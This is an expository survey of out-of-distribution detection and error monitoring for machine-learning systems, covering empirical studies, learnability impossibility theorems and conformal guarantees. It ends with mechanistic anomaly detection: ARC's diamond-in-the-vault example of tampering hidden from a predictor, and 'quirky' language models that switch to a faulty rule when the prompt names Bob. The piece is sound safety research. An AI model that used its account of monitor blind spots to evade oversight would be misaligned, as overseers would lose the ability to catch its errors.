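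They also argue that the scope has a clearer boundary than the training distribution. Their network labelled 94% of the ordinary photographs correctly, 80% at a brightness factor of 2, 55% at 3 and 38% at 4. It is hard to pick the factor at which an image becomes out-of-distribution, whereas judging a label right or wrong seems to need no such cutoff. The argument mostly holds, but they wonder whether the brightest dog image still counts as a dog, and an image without an agreed answer is neither inside nor outside the scope. Somebody also has to know the right answer, which is easy for a labelled benchmark and much harder for, say, a page of legal advice from a language model.

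### What a perfect OOD detector would miss

Guérin and colleagues knew which of their test images were foreign, so they could simulate a perfect OOD detector and count how many of a network's errors it would catch. They paired each of three familiar datasets (CIFAR-10, CIFAR-100 and house numbers) with nine foreign ones. Three contained new classes, three contained brightened, blurred or pixelated images, and three contained adversarial attacks, which are small deliberate changes meant to mislead a network. They tested each pairing on two networks, for a total of 54 tests.

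A network cannot be right about a class it has no label for, so an OOD detector should work best on new classes. Even there, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors, and all the errors it missed were on familiar images. It caught a smaller share on altered images and attacks, where it also rejected many correct outputs.

These results probably flatter the detector, because foreign images were so common in the tests. Let $u$ be the share of unfamiliar inputs, and let $e_U$ and $e_F$ be the system's error rates on unfamiliar and familiar inputs. A perfect OOD detector catches this share of all errors:

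$$\frac{u\,e_U}{u\,e_U + (1-u)\,e_F}$$

They report the error rates below for a single network on CIFAR-10, with $e_F$ = 6.3%. The last two columns follow from the formula.

| Unfamiliar images | Error rate on them | Errors caught if half of all images are unfamiliar | Errors caught if 1% are unfamiliar |
|---|---|---|---|
| New classes | 100% | 94% | 14% |
| Brightness factor 4 | 62% | 91% | 9% |
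| Brightness factor 3 | 45% | 88% | 7% |
| Brightness factor 2 | 20% | 76% | 3% |

If one image in a hundred is unfamiliar, at least 86% of the errors happen on familiar images, which the detector does not flag. The images that pass have an error rate of 6.3% in every row, which is the network's ordinary error rate. Better OOD detection cannot lower this rate, because the calculation already assumes a perfect detector.

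OOD detection results can also mislead an engineer choosing between real monitors. Guérin and colleagues compared Outside-the-Box, which draws boxes around the training features and flags whatever falls outside them, with the Mahalanobis distance and with MSP and energy scores, each of these two scores with and without ReAct. Outside-the-Box clearly caught the largest share of errors but had no clear lead in catching OOD images. The benefit of ReAct was also easier to see when they judged monitors by the errors caught rather than the OOD images caught.

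Their last experiment changed which examples a monitor learns from. One network misclassified 127 of its own 50,000 training images. An OOD detector should treat these images as familiar, but a monitor meant to catch errors doesn't need to. When such images were left out of the monitor's training examples, a simple version of Outside-the-Box caught 77% of errors, up from 75%, and about 68% of its alarms were still justified.

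### A dog with the features of a cat

The simulated detector could tell the rows apart perfectly. Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* that detectors built on a trained classifier cannot be expected to do this. A distance score measures whether an image's features are unusual, and a softmax or energy score measures how unsure the classifier is about the label. Neither measures the probability that the image came from a different source.

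One of their experiments shows how a distance score fails. They trained a network on only three CIFAR-10 classes, airplanes, cats and trucks, and it reached 95% accuracy. Training favours features that help separate these classes. Fur, for example, is enough to tell a cat from a truck. The details that distinguish a cat from a dog would not reduce the training error, so training does not push the network to represent them. When they then showed it dogs, the dogs' features overlapped almost entirely with the cats' features. A typical dog was closer to the cat mean than to the other class means, and about as close to it as many cats were. The Mahalanobis score had an AUROC of 0.537, barely better than chance. The network mislabels every one of these dogs, because "dog" is not one of its classes.

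Softmax confidence can fail in the same way. Li and colleagues trained a small network to tell cars from trucks, and it labelled dogs as trucks with nearly the same distribution of confidence scores as real trucks. If the two distributions were identical, no confidence threshold could separate the dogs from the trucks.

A classifier can also be uncertain about familiar images. Many ImageNet photographs show several objects, perhaps a desk with a keyboard and a mug, but each has only one label. Li and colleagues compared such photographs with ImageNet-OOD, a collection of images from outside ImageNet's 1,000 classes, and uncertainty scores separated the two with an AUROC of only about 0.6.

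Whether this counts against uncertainty scores depends on what they are for. A network that assigns similar probabilities to "desk" and "mug" is more likely to give the wrong label, so an alarm may be justified even though the photograph is familiar. The score may still help detect wrong outputs even though it has failed to separate familiar inputs from unfamiliar ones.

Li and colleagues also tried to measure how much of the failure comes from the features themselves. They trained an "oracle", a linear classifier, on the features of images labelled as familiar or foreign. A real detector doesn't have these labels. They call the oracle's error irreducible. Even with features from a very large network pre-trained on internet-scale data, the oracle's AUROC on ImageNet-OOD was below 0.95.

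Existing detectors did worse than the oracle, largely because most feature directions do not help distinguish familiar images from foreign ones. Keeping only the most useful directions raised the Mahalanobis AUROC by more than 0.10 on average. However, the best directions for one foreign dataset were bad for others, so an engineer would have to know the kind of anomaly in advance.

"Irreducible" may be too strong a word, because the oracle uses only a flat boundary through the features of the last hidden layer. A curved boundary or features from an earlier layer might separate more of the images, and COMBOOD uses earlier layers for this reason. But a richer detector would help only if the network had kept the relevant information in some layer.

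### Four attempted remedies

Combining scores might catch inputs that a single score misses. Li and colleagues added the Mahalanobis and MSP scores, which helped on Textures for some networks but gave no clear advantage on iNaturalist or ImageNet-OOD. Combining scores also cannot distinguish a dog from a cat if their features match, because their logits will match too.

Outlier exposure improved detection on most of the foreign datasets, though not on handwritten digits. But it also reduced a CIFAR-10 classifier's accuracy by more than 10% on distorted or differently sourced pictures of its own classes. The training moved some images from the bottom left cell of the table to the bottom right, because the classifier now made errors on unfamiliar inputs it could handle before.

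Another option is to give the classifier an extra label for "anything else". Li and colleagues trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as examples of everything else. It correctly gave bottles and cans the extra label, but it did poorly on hamsters and mice, which are closer to the familiar classes.

They also examined methods that estimate how uncertain the network's own parameters are. This uncertainty shrinks as the training set grows, so in their experiment OOD detection got worse as they added training data.

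Some poor results elsewhere come from errors in the benchmark. *Decodable but Not Detectable* (2026) traced low scores on another benchmark to a class that was counted as foreign even though it was in the training data. Correcting this raised the AUROC from 0.326 to 0.911. A low AUROC on a published benchmark therefore doesn't by itself prove that the detector was measuring the wrong thing, though the dog experiments don't have this flaw.

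### How closely errors follow unfamiliarity

A practical reply to both critiques is that a detector can be a useful proxy for error wherever errors cluster on unfamiliar inputs. In the brightness experiment, the network's error rate was about 3 times its ordinary level at a brightness factor of 2, and about 10 times at a factor of 4. Flagging very bright images would therefore remove many errors for each correct output lost. How far this holds for other systems has to be tested, and the results vary a great deal.

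Unfamiliar inputs are only weakly linked to larger errors in models that predict the properties of materials. In *MOOD*, Yu, Pasarkar and Dieng (2026) held out groups such as carbides or cubic crystals from training and treated them as unfamiliar. In 111 of 264 combinations of model, property and held-out group, the model predicted the unfamiliar materials at least as well as the familiar ones. All 15 detectors tested were close to chance at recognising the held-out groups, and the best had a mean AUROC of 0.531.

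In the 153 harder cases, however, distance and density detectors performed better when the error rose more. These detectors therefore seem to respond more to unfamiliar inputs that increase error than to harmless ones, but the practical benefit was modest. Yu and colleagues withheld the predictions that a detector rated most anomalous and measured the gain on a scale where 0 means withholding at random and 1 means withholding the worst predictions first. The detectors scored between 0.14 and 0.37.

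Results on brain recordings are more encouraging. Bomatter and Gouk (2026), in *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments*, altered electroencephalography (EEG) recordings to mimic problems that can occur in a clinic, such as a wrong sampling rate or swapped electrodes. Scores from the diagnostic classifier, including MSP and energy, largely failed to detect the alterations, while scores from a generative model did considerably better. Yet both kinds of score predicted the classifier's errors, partly because some of those errors were on ordinary but difficult recordings. This supports the claim that uncertainty differs from unfamiliarity, and shows that an uncertainty score can predict errors well even when it fails as an OOD detector.

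In *From Misclassifications to Outliers*, Li, Sha and colleagues (2026) measured how much an OOD score adds to softmax confidence for images. Each system had to accept the familiar images it labelled correctly and reject everything else, and it could use a separate threshold for each score. They rated the systems by F1, which combines the share of accepted images that should have been accepted with the share of familiar images that were both accepted and correctly labelled. A system scores 100 only if it accepts and correctly labels every familiar image and rejects every unfamiliar one.

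| Familiar data | Foreign data | MSP alone | MSP with the best OOD score added |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-100 | Near | 67.4 | 67.7 |
| CIFAR-100 | Far | 57.0 | 59.2 |
| ImageNet | Near | 70.6 | 70.7 |
| ImageNet | Far | 79.1 | 79.6 |

The gains are small, and tiny for near OOD, even though the test chose the best thresholds in hindsight. Mahalanobis distance alone reached 56.2 and 47.8 on CIFAR-100, well below MSP. Thresholds also transferred poorly in a separate test, where those tuned with CIFAR-10 as the foreign data gave an F1 of 26.0 when the foreign images were handwritten digits, compared with 31.9 for thresholds tuned on the digits.

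*Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection* (2026) also cites several studies in which methods optimised for OOD detection did relatively poorly at detecting failures. *One Model, Many Behaviors* (2026) compared 56 models and found that OOD detection improves with accuracy only up to a point, after which more sophisticated training can make it worse. A team could therefore reduce its system's errors and get worse OOD detection results.

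### Predicting errors directly

The alternative is to build a score that estimates how likely the output is to be wrong, or how large its error will be, and to test that score against the actual errors. The simplest example is maximum softmax probability (MSP). *Round-Trip Consistency* (2026) takes this approach with a model that simulates magnetised fluids. It converts a consistency check on the model's simulation into a calibrated estimate of the error, so that an engineer can use a slower method when the estimate is too high.

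Systems that predict the results of actions particularly need such a score, because the model's own mistakes can hide an unfamiliar situation from a detector. *Sensitivity Shaping for Latent Modeling* (2026) proves this for detectors that check the state that a learned model predicts will come next. Suppose that a command to a robot differs from a familiar one by $d$. The real outcome changes by at least $m$ per unit of $d$, but the model's prediction changes by at most $L$, which is smaller. If the prediction error for the familiar command was $\varepsilon$, then

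$$\text{error} \ge (m - L)\,d - \varepsilon, \qquad \text{rise in OOD score} \le K L\, d,$$

where $K$ is the most that the score can change per unit of change in the predicted state. Take $m = 1$, $L = 0.2$, $K = 1$ and $\varepsilon = 0.1$, and let the familiar command score 0.5 below the threshold. The detector then accepts every command up to $d = 2.5$, where the error is at least 1.9, or 19 times the original one. A model that responds even less would make larger errors and raise fewer alarms.

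*Failure Prediction at Runtime for Generative Robot Policies* (Römer, Kobras and colleagues, 2025) tested both approaches on robots that had learned from demonstrations to do five tasks, including stacking blocks, pushing a chair and folding a rope into a pretzel. The researchers changed block sizes, starting positions and other conditions to create unfamiliar situations, then sorted the runs into the same four cells as the table above. One pure OOD detector, which measured the distance to clusters of familiar observations, raised an alarm in 76% of the successful runs, so the robots could often cope with what it flagged.

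FIPER, a failure monitor for robots, combines two signals. One is an OOD score for what the robot sees. The other measures how widely the possible next movements generated by the robot's control program scatter. If the movements fall into clear groups, such as passing an obstacle on the left or on the right, the program has definite options. If they scatter, it probably has no clear course of action. FIPER raises an alarm only if both signals stay high over a short period. It caught 91% of failures, on average about 30% of the way through the time allowed, but also raised false alarms in 35% of successful runs. Raising an alarm on either signal caught practically all failures but raised false alarms in 95% of successful runs. Both signals evidently carry information about failures, but even together they cause many false alarms.

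FIPER learns only from successful runs. Römer and colleagues argue that provoking failures would endanger the robot and its surroundings, and that there are too many kinds of failure to collect. *World Model Failure Classification and Anomaly Detection for Autonomous Inspection* (2026), however, points out that failures often occur during training anyway, so developers could use them to improve a detector. Whether this is practical probably depends on the application, since developers can safely let a robot drop blocks in a laboratory but can't let a car hit pedestrians.

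The lack of failure data also limits what anyone can prove about such a monitor. Römer and colleagues prove that FIPER's probability of raising a false alarm on a familiar, successful run is at most a chosen level, if new runs come from the same distribution as the calibration runs. They have no matching bound on missed failures, because that would require examples of failures. The false-alarm bound also does not cover the type of threshold that gave the 91% result.

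## Can any detector learn to catch every kind of unfamiliar input?

Like FIPER's developers, developers of OOD detectors usually have plenty of familiar inputs but no sample of the foreign ones that will turn up later. Learning theory shows that no amount of training data and no algorithm can make up for the missing sample unless the developers assume something about the foreign inputs in advance.

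### The learning problem

Call the source of familiar inputs $D_{in}$ and the source of foreign inputs $D_{out}$. A "world" is one such pair. The learner draws training examples from $D_{in}$ only and produces a detector $h$, which accepts or flags each input. In operation, a share $\alpha$ of the inputs comes from $D_{out}$. The detector's risk is the share of all inputs on which it makes the wrong decision:

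$$R(h) = (1-\alpha) \cdot \text{false alarm rate} + \alpha \cdot \text{miss rate}$$

If a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs is unfamiliar, a detector that flags nothing has a risk of $\alpha$, and one that flags everything has a risk of $1-\alpha$. When 1% of inputs are unfamiliar, a useful detector therefore needs a risk below 0.01.

The learning algorithm is given a list of possible worlds but not which one its data come from. In *On the Learnability of Out-of-distribution Detection*, Fang, Li and colleagues (2024) call detection learnable if a single algorithm approaches the lowest achievable risk as its training set grows, at a rate that holds in every world on the list. In *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection*, Garov and Chaudhuri (2025) distinguish uniform learnability from a looser requirement, non-uniform learnability. Under uniform learnability, developers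 can fix a sample size in advance that is large enough for every world. Under non-uniform learnability, the algorithm may keep drawing examples until it has enough, and the number needed may vary without limit from world to world.

### Worlds that produce the same training data

Fang and colleagues prove that learning fails for any non-trivial family of detectors if the list contains every possible world. It fails because the two sources can overlap, so that some inputs could come from either. Suppose an image is twice as likely under $D_{in}$ as under $D_{out}$. The best decision is to accept it if $\alpha$, the fraction of all inputs that are foreign, is below two thirds, and to flag it otherwise. But the training data contain no information about $\alpha$, so the learner has to guess.

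The usual detectors can fail even when normal and unfamiliar inputs don't overlap. The relevant theorem uses the VC dimension, a measure of how flexible a family of detectors is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs that the family can divide into accepted and flagged in every possible way. A finite VC dimension is enough for ordinary supervised learning to succeed, but Fang and colleagues show that in OOD detection such a family fails if its detectors can accept infinitely many inputs and every input is flagged by at least one of them. For fully connected neural networks, including those that use MSP or energy scores, detection without overlap is learnable only if the number of possible inputs is finite. They prove a similar result for AUROC, so a badly chosen threshold doesn't fully explain the failure.

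Garov and Chaudhuri ruled out the explanation that these networks are too inflexible. They allowed the detector to accept any set of inputs and the learner to draw any number of examples. Learning still fails, even though the two sources never overlap.

Their proof needs only numbers on a line. Suppose familiar inputs are spread evenly between 0 and 1, and the learner draws a million of them. The chance that any of them lands in a particular gap one billionth wide is about 0.1%. So the training data would almost certainly look the same in a second world, where familiar inputs never fall in this gap and every foreign input is the same number $y$ inside it. If the detector accepts $y$, it misses every foreign input in the second world. To keep its expected risk there at or below $\lambda$, the learner can accept $y$ with a probability of at most about $\lambda/\alpha$.

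But $y$ could have been any number between 0 and 1, so the learner has to be equally reluctant to accept all of them. In the first world, where every one of these numbers is familiar, it then accepts at most a share $\lambda/\alpha$ of the familiar inputs and flags the rest. Its risk in that world is also at most $\lambda$, so

$$\lambda \ge (1-\alpha)\left(1 - \frac{\lambda}{\alpha}\right), \qquad \text{which gives} \qquad \lambda \ge \alpha(1-\alpha).$$

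A billion examples would not help, because the gap could be narrower still. If 1% of inputs are foreign, the bound is 0.0099, while a detector that never raises an alarm has a risk of 0.01. No learner is guaranteed to do noticeably better than that across all these worlds.

### No free lunch

In ordinary learning theory, a "no free lunch" theorem shows that no algorithm succeeds on every problem. Garov and Chaudhuri prove a version for OOD detection. It applies when there are arbitrarily large sets of inputs that the listed worlds divide into familiar and foreign in every possible way, and the probabilities within each source can vary freely. It doesn't depend on tiny gaps.

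Take a learner with 1,000 training examples and a set of 3,000 inputs. Choose 2,000 of these at random to be familiar, each equally common, and make the other 1,000 foreign, also equally common. The learner sees at most 1,000 of the familiar inputs. At least 2,000 inputs remain unseen, including all the foreign ones, and the training data give no hint as to which is which. If the detector accepts all the unseen inputs, it misses every foreign one and has a risk of $\alpha$. If it flags them all, it flags at least half of the familiar traffic, which gives a risk of at least $(1-\alpha)/2$. Accepting some and flagging others cannot beat the better of these two choices, so in at least one world

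$$\text{expected risk} \ge \min\left\{\alpha, \frac{1-\alpha}{2}\right\}.$$

When at most a third of inputs are foreign, the smaller value is $\alpha$, which is the risk of having no detector at all.

This argument also implies that it helps little to have a finite number of possible digital images. A CIFAR-10 image consists of 3,072 numbers with 256 possible values each, so about $10^{7398}$ such images are possible. If any of them could be familiar or unfamiliar, a learner would need more than a third of them as training examples before it could guarantee anything better than this bound.

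### Accepting only what no possible world calls foreign

A cautious learner can avoid misses by paying for it in false alarms. Garov and Chaudhuri describe a procedure that considers every listed world that could have produced the training examples $S$. It accepts an input only if none of these worlds counts it as foreign:

$$\mathcal{B}(S) = \bigcap_{\text{worlds consistent with } S} \{x : x \notin \text{support of } D_{out}\}$$

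The support of a source is roughly the set of inputs it can produce. The miss rate is zero as long as the true world is on the list. But if the list contains every world without overlap, the procedure accepts only the training examples and flags everything else. The procedure becomes useful when the developers can shorten the list.

The same rule appears in an older problem, learning from positive examples alone. *Surprises in Proper Positive-Only Learning* (Ben-David, Mansouri and colleagues, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Leslie Valiant's 1984 suggestion that one might reasonably discuss the distribution of the attributes of elephants but prefer not to discuss that of non-elephants. In the paper's version of the rule, the learner accepts an input only if every candidate classifier that fits the positive examples accepts it. A learner can succeed with positive examples alone if and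 only if the family of all finite intersections of candidate classifiers has a finite VC dimension.

Suppose a machine's normal region is a rectangle, bounded by an unknown range of temperatures and an unknown range of speeds. After normal examples at 5 to 20 degrees and 30 to 50 km/h, the rule accepts exactly that rectangle, and more examples enlarge it until it nearly fills the true one. This works because the intersection of two rectangles is another rectangle (or empty), so the family stays simple. If the normal region instead lies on one side of an unknown straight line, as when higher speeds are acceptable only at lower temperatures, learning it from normal examples alone is impossible, because the intersections of such regions are polygons with any number of sides, and their VC dimension is infinite. Learning it would be easy with examples from both sides of the line.

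### What developers have to assume

Garov and Chaudhuri work out which assumptions make detection learnable. In the table, "bounded extent" means that no two familiar inputs are more than a known distance $R$ apart.

| Assumption, in addition to no overlap | Learnable if the learner can keep drawing examples? | Learnable with a sample size fixed in advance? |
|---|---|---|
| None | No | No |
| Foreign inputs are more than a known distance $\tau$ from familiar ones | Yes | With bounded extent |
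| One of the two sources has a smooth density | Yes | With bounded extent |
| The familiar region is convex (two or more dimensions) | No | No |
| The familiar region is convex and its source has a density | Yes | No, even with bounded extent |

The detector is simplest when every foreign input is more than some minimum distance $\tau$ from all normal inputs. It accepts any input within $\tau$ of a training example, and it can't miss a foreign input because none is that close. It resembles the nearest-neighbour detector of Sun and colleagues. Fang and colleagues report that such a detector converges to the right answer if the minimum distance holds and the input space is closed and bounded.

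The number of examples required is another matter. Garov and Chaudhuri cover the familiar region with cubes so small that one training example in a cube is enough to accept all of it. In $n$ dimensions, they need up to

$$M = \left(\frac{2\sqrt{n}\,R}{\tau}\right)^n$$

cubes, and about $(M/\epsilon)\ln(M/\delta)$ examples to get the risk below $\epsilon$ with probability $1-\delta$. If $R$ is ten times $\tau$ and both $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ are 0.01, two dimensions require about 900,000 examples and ten dimensions about $5 \times 10^{21}$. For a network with 512 features, $M$ alone is about $10^{1360}$.

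These figures are upper bounds, and far fewer examples are enough if the familiar data occupy only a small part of the space. Without that assumption, the number of examples needed does grow exponentially with the number of dimensions. A ball of diameter $10\tau$ in 512 dimensions can hold at least $5^{512}$, or about $10^{358}$, points that are further than $\tau$ from each other, and the no-free-lunch argument applies to these points.

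A smoothness condition, which limits how quickly a density can change, can replace the strict minimum distance between familiar and foreign inputs. A density $f$ is Hölder continuous if $|f(x)-f(y)| \le C\,|x-y|^\gamma$ for some constants $C$ and $\gamma$. Since the sources do not overlap, the foreign density is zero at every familiar input. With $C = \gamma = 1$, it is at most 0.01 at a distance of 0.01 from a familiar input, so few foreign inputs lie close to familiar ones. A detector that accepts only small cubes around its training examples will therefore rarely accept a foreign input. If the familiar density is smooth instead, the detector accepts only cubes that contain enough training examples. In either case, the developers have to know $C$ and $\gamma$ beforehand.

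Convexity means that every point on the straight line between two familiar inputs is also familiar, so the detector can accept the convex hull of its training examples, the smallest convex region that contains them. Garov and Chaudhuri's counterexample places nearly all familiar inputs on a circle. The hull of any finite set of training examples is then a polygon that touches the circle only at those examples, so nearly every new familiar input lies outside it and sets off a false alarm.

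### Could a deployed system check the assumptions?

Some of these conditions are easy to meet. A camera's pixel values lie between 0 and 255, so its images have bounded extent. For other data, Garov and Chaudhuri substitute a ball that is likely to contain most of the familiar source. The ball is centred on one example from that source and extends to the most distant of $(2/\epsilon)\ln(2/\delta)$ more. With $\epsilon$ and $\delta$ both at 0.02, about 460 more examples are enough for the ball to contain at least 99% of the source with 99% probability.

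Smoothness of the familiar density is harder to check, because no finite sample can rule out a narrow gap between the training examples. The minimum-distance assumption also depends on $D_{out}$, from which the developers have no data. They can test this assumption on foreign inputs they collect themselves. A single input within $\tau$ of a training example disproves it, but even if all the collected inputs lie further away, a new kind of foreign input may fall within $\tau$.

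Distances also depend on how the system represents its inputs. The condition fails for the network in Li and colleagues' experiment that gave dogs and cats nearly the same features, even though no picture of a dog is a picture of a cat. Le Lan and Dinh (2020), in *Perfect Density Models Cannot Guarantee Anomaly Detection*, make a related argument about density scores. Suppose a sensor reading $x$ is spread evenly between 0 and 1, so that readings of 0.1 and 0.9 have the same density. If an engineer records $x^2$ instead, the first reading has nine times the density of the second, although the recording contains the same information. A detector that flags low densities therefore relies on an assumption about the choice of coordinates, even if its density estimates are perfect.

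Operators can also gather evidence after deployment, when the system receives an unlabelled mixture of familiar and unfamiliar inputs. If many of these inputs fall in a region that had none in training, that region is suspect. Ben-David and colleagues cite work showing that learning from positive and unlabelled examples is a different problem from learning from positive examples alone, so this data can help. But if ten inputs in a million are dangerous, a log of a million inputs will contain only about ten of them, and the system will already have handled them.

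Labelled examples of what should be rejected help more. *(Im)possibility of Automated Hallucination Detection in Large Language Models* (2025) proves that detecting a language model's false statements is typically impossible if the detector learns only from correct statements, but becomes possible if it also learns from false statements labelled as such. The result concerns wrong outputs rather than unfamiliar inputs, but in both cases the detector lacks labelled examples of what to reject. The paper leaves open how many false statements a detector would need.

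### Conformal p-values

Developers can get one guarantee without assuming anything about foreign inputs, but it covers only false alarms. Bates, Candès and colleagues (2021), in *Testing for Outliers with Conformal p-values*, analyse the conformal method that Hashemi and colleagues used for their neuron monitor, which works with any score. The developers set aside $n$ familiar inputs $X_1, \dots, X_n$ that they did not use to train the detector. If higher scores again mean less familiar inputs, the p-value of a new input $x$ is

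$$p(x) = \frac{1 + \#\{i : s(X_i) \ge s(x)\}}{n+1},$$

where $\#$ counts the calibration inputs that score at least as high as $x$.

If four of 99 calibration inputs score at least as high as the new input, its p-value is $(1+4)/100 = 0.05$. An input that scores higher than all 99 gets 0.01, the lowest possible value, and one that scores lower than all of them gets 1. Developers who will tolerate a false alarm rate of 5% flag every input with a p-value of 0.05 or less.

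If the new input comes from the same source as the other 99, its score is equally likely to take any of the 100 places in the ranking, ties aside, so it has a 5% chance of ranking in the top five. This is true however good or bad the score is. A detector that assigned scores at random would still have the promised false alarm rate of 5%, but it would miss 95% of foreign inputs.

A foreign input's score could rank anywhere among the calibration scores. If dogs' scores are distributed like cats' scores, the detector flags about 5% of dogs. If foreign inputs score as more familiar than the training data, as house numbers did under Glow, it flags even fewer. A p-value of 0.6 therefore means only that 59 of the 99 calibration inputs looked at least as unusual as the input being tested, not that this input has a 60% probability of being familiar.

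Even the guarantee about false alarms holds only on average over the calibration sets that the developers might have drawn. With 99 calibration inputs and a nominal rate of 5%, about one team in ten would get a detector with a true false alarm rate above 8%. Bates and colleagues construct stricter p-values that are valid for a chosen share of teams, such as 90%, though detectors that use them can catch fewer outliers.

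*Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) also describes a further problem with using one calibration set for many new inputs. If the calibration inputs happen to look unusually ordinary, every later input will seem a little stranger than it is. An operator might pool a batch's p-values using Fisher's method, a standard formula, to test whether the batch contains anything foreign. Bates and colleagues show that with a large calibration set and a batch three times its size, a test with a nominal false alarm rate of 5% has an actual rate of 20.5%.

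When false alarms far outnumber real ones, an operator may prefer to limit the false discovery rate, the expected share of alarms that are false. Bates and colleagues prove that the usual method for this, the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, still works on average with conformal p-values. However, the procedure can stay within the limit by raising no alarms at all. Suppose a batch of 1,000 inputs contains ten foreign ones, and the operator wants at most 10% of alarms to be false. The procedure flags $k$ inputs only if each has a p-value of at most $k \times 0.1/1000$. With 99 calibration inputs, the lowest possible p-value is 0.01, so the procedure can flag inputs only if at least 100 of them have that value. Only about ten familiar inputs and at most ten foreign ones will, so the procedure will almost certainly flag nothing, however strange the foreign inputs are. Even to be able to raise as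 few as ten alarms, it would need about 1,000 calibration inputs.

### Are the worst cases realistic?

The impossibility theorems concern how a learner performs in the worst world on the list, as though an opponent had chosen it. Garov and Chaudhuri acknowledge that no opponent makes this choice when researchers test detectors on benchmarks. They suspect that an average-case analysis would give more encouraging results, but leave it to future work. A foreign source hidden in a gap one billionth wide is far-fetched. The theory is also consistent with the good scores on far-OOD benchmarks, since photographs and handwritten digits are plausibly at least a minimum distance apart. The theorems therefore don't show that OOD detection can't work.

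The objection is weaker for near-OOD inputs, where a minimum distance is least plausible. Fang and colleagues note that some near-OOD tasks may involve overlap, and they call it an open question when such detection is feasible. *A Less Biased Evaluation of Out-of-distribution Sample Detectors* (2018) reports that the detectors of the time approached random guessing as the tests moved to realistic, high-dimensional images. Detectors have improved since, but their near-OOD error rates remain high. Difficult cases also don't have to be contrived. If an input is normal only when an even number of its features are present, changing any one feature of a normal input makes it abnormal, so closeness to familiar inputs is no evidence of normality. Some systems also have opponents, who can look for abnormal inputs that a detector accepts.

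An average-case analysis would also need a probability for each possible source of unfamiliar input, and the training data cannot provide these. Developers could state the probabilities themselves and derive a bound on the miss rate, but the bound would be only as reliable as their list of possible sources. Fang and colleagues conclude that nobody should expect one detector to work in every scenario and that different scenarios need different algorithms. The developers of a self-driving car in open traffic would have to know which scenarios to prepare for.

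## Can looking inside the model show that it behaves normally?

Developers who cannot list every unfamiliar situation in advance could instead check how a model produces each output. Mechanistic anomaly detection is meant to flag outputs that a model produced through an unusual internal process, even when the input and output both look ordinary. OOD detection, by contrast, checks whether an input resembles earlier ones.

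Paul Christiano of the Alignment Research Center (ARC), which works on AI alignment theory, set out the idea in ARC's *Mechanistic anomaly detection and ELK* (2022). ELK stands for "eliciting latent knowledge", the problem of finding out what information a model has about the world when nobody can trust or check its output.

### The diamond in the vault

Suppose cameras watch a diamond in a vault, and a model predicts very accurately what they will show over the next hour. The owners use the model to compare security plans. For one plan, it predicts that the cameras will keep showing what looks like the diamond. The diamond might still be in the vault, but a robber could also have replaced it with a fake or tampered with the cameras. The predicted pictures are the same in all these cases, so the owners can't tell from them whether the plan works.

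Developers would have to know why the model predicts pictures of the diamond. The diamond appears as a very specific pattern of millions of pixels, which is consistent across several camera angles and hardly changes over time. Christiano assumes a training set in which the diamond appears safe only when it really is. Something in the model's weights, the numbers that training adjusts, must then produce this pattern. If the model simulates physics in detail, the explanation might be that light keeps reflecting off a stable arrangement of atoms. Christiano calls this the normal reason for the diamond to appear on camera. The explanation has to describe the model's computation. Saying that the model predicts these pictures because its developers trained it to match reality is not enough, since that would be just as true of an accurate prediction of a fake.

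If a robber swaps the diamond for a fake between two video frames, the picture stays the same, but not for the normal reason. Normally it stays the same because the diamond's atoms are in a stable arrangement, so small disturbances cannot dislodge them. The swap is a huge disturbance, so that reason does not apply even if the fake happens to match the diamond atom for atom. Christiano suggests that nobody may be able to steal the diamond while it still appears on camera for the normal reason. If an action did leave that reason intact, he thinks one could plausibly define it as not stealing the diamond.

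### How much do the usual reasons explain?

The general version of the problem starts with a number $f(x)$ that depends on the model's output for input $x$, such as the predicted probability that the diamond will appear safe. On a trusted training set $D$, this number varies around its mean $\mathbb{E}[f]$. For a new input $x^*$, the deviation is

$$f(x^*) - \mathbb{E}[f],$$

and a mechanistic detector should work out how much of it comes from the mechanisms that cause the variation on $D$, and how much from new ones.

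A model can handle an odd input by its normal mechanism and an ordinary input by an abnormal one, so a check of the mechanism need not depend on how strange the input is. Christiano gives the example of a language model writing a story in which a character answers a factual question incorrectly. The model may not have the right answer, or it may have it but predict that the character would not know it or would lie. Either mechanism could produce the same wrong sentence in the same sort of story.

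A normal mechanism can also produce a wrong output. The network that labelled an ordinary frog as a ship may have used the same features as it does for every other photograph, in which case even a perfect mechanistic detector would not flag the error. The method is meant to catch outputs that look right but come from an abnormal mechanism.

A model may have many reasons for predicting that the diamond will appear safe, and the developers may not know which of them are bad. ARC sketches a cautious rule for this situation. The developers prepare the training set carefully enough to believe that all the bad reasons together account for less than a share $\varepsilon$ of the cases where the diamond appears safe. Any set of reasons that accounts for at least $1-\varepsilon$ of these cases is then "plausibly good". A new case passes only if every plausibly good set of reasons explains it. Here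 are some invented shares:

| Reason why the diamond appears safe | Share of training cases |
|---|---|
| Nobody tries to steal it | 90% |
| A lock stops the thief | 9.9% |
| Someone tampers with the cameras | 0.1% |

Let $\varepsilon$ be 1%. If we leave out tampering, the other reasons still account for 99.9% of cases, so they form a plausibly good set. That set does not explain a new case of tampering, so the rule flags it. If we leave out the lock, the other reasons account for only 90.1% of cases, so every plausibly good set includes the lock and the rule passes cases where a lock stops the thief. Nobody has to label tampering as bad or locks as good.

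But suppose there are twenty kinds of lock, each responsible for 0.495% of cases. Leaving out any one of them still leaves more than 99%, so the rule flags every case in which a lock worked, or nearly 10% of the training set. Lowering $\varepsilon$ to 0.2% prevents these false alarms, but only helps if the developers know that tampering is rarer than that. Christiano considers such false alarms mild and manageable. He also points out that a "reason" has to be something like a term in a sum, which one can include or leave out. The rule would not work if a reason could be any hand-picked collection of cases.

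The rule requires a list of the model's reasons and how much each one contributes, which nobody can yet produce for a large neural network. Experiments have therefore used cruder methods.

### Alice and Bob

In *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*, Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) created language models that answer questions in two ways. If the prompt contains the name Alice, the model answers as accurately as it can. If it contains the name Bob, the model follows a faulty rule. Under Bob's rules, a city has more than 30,000 inhabitants if it is in one of the ten most populous countries, and a sum is correct if its first digit is one too high. Some of these rules often give the right answer, so the answer alone may not show which method the model used.

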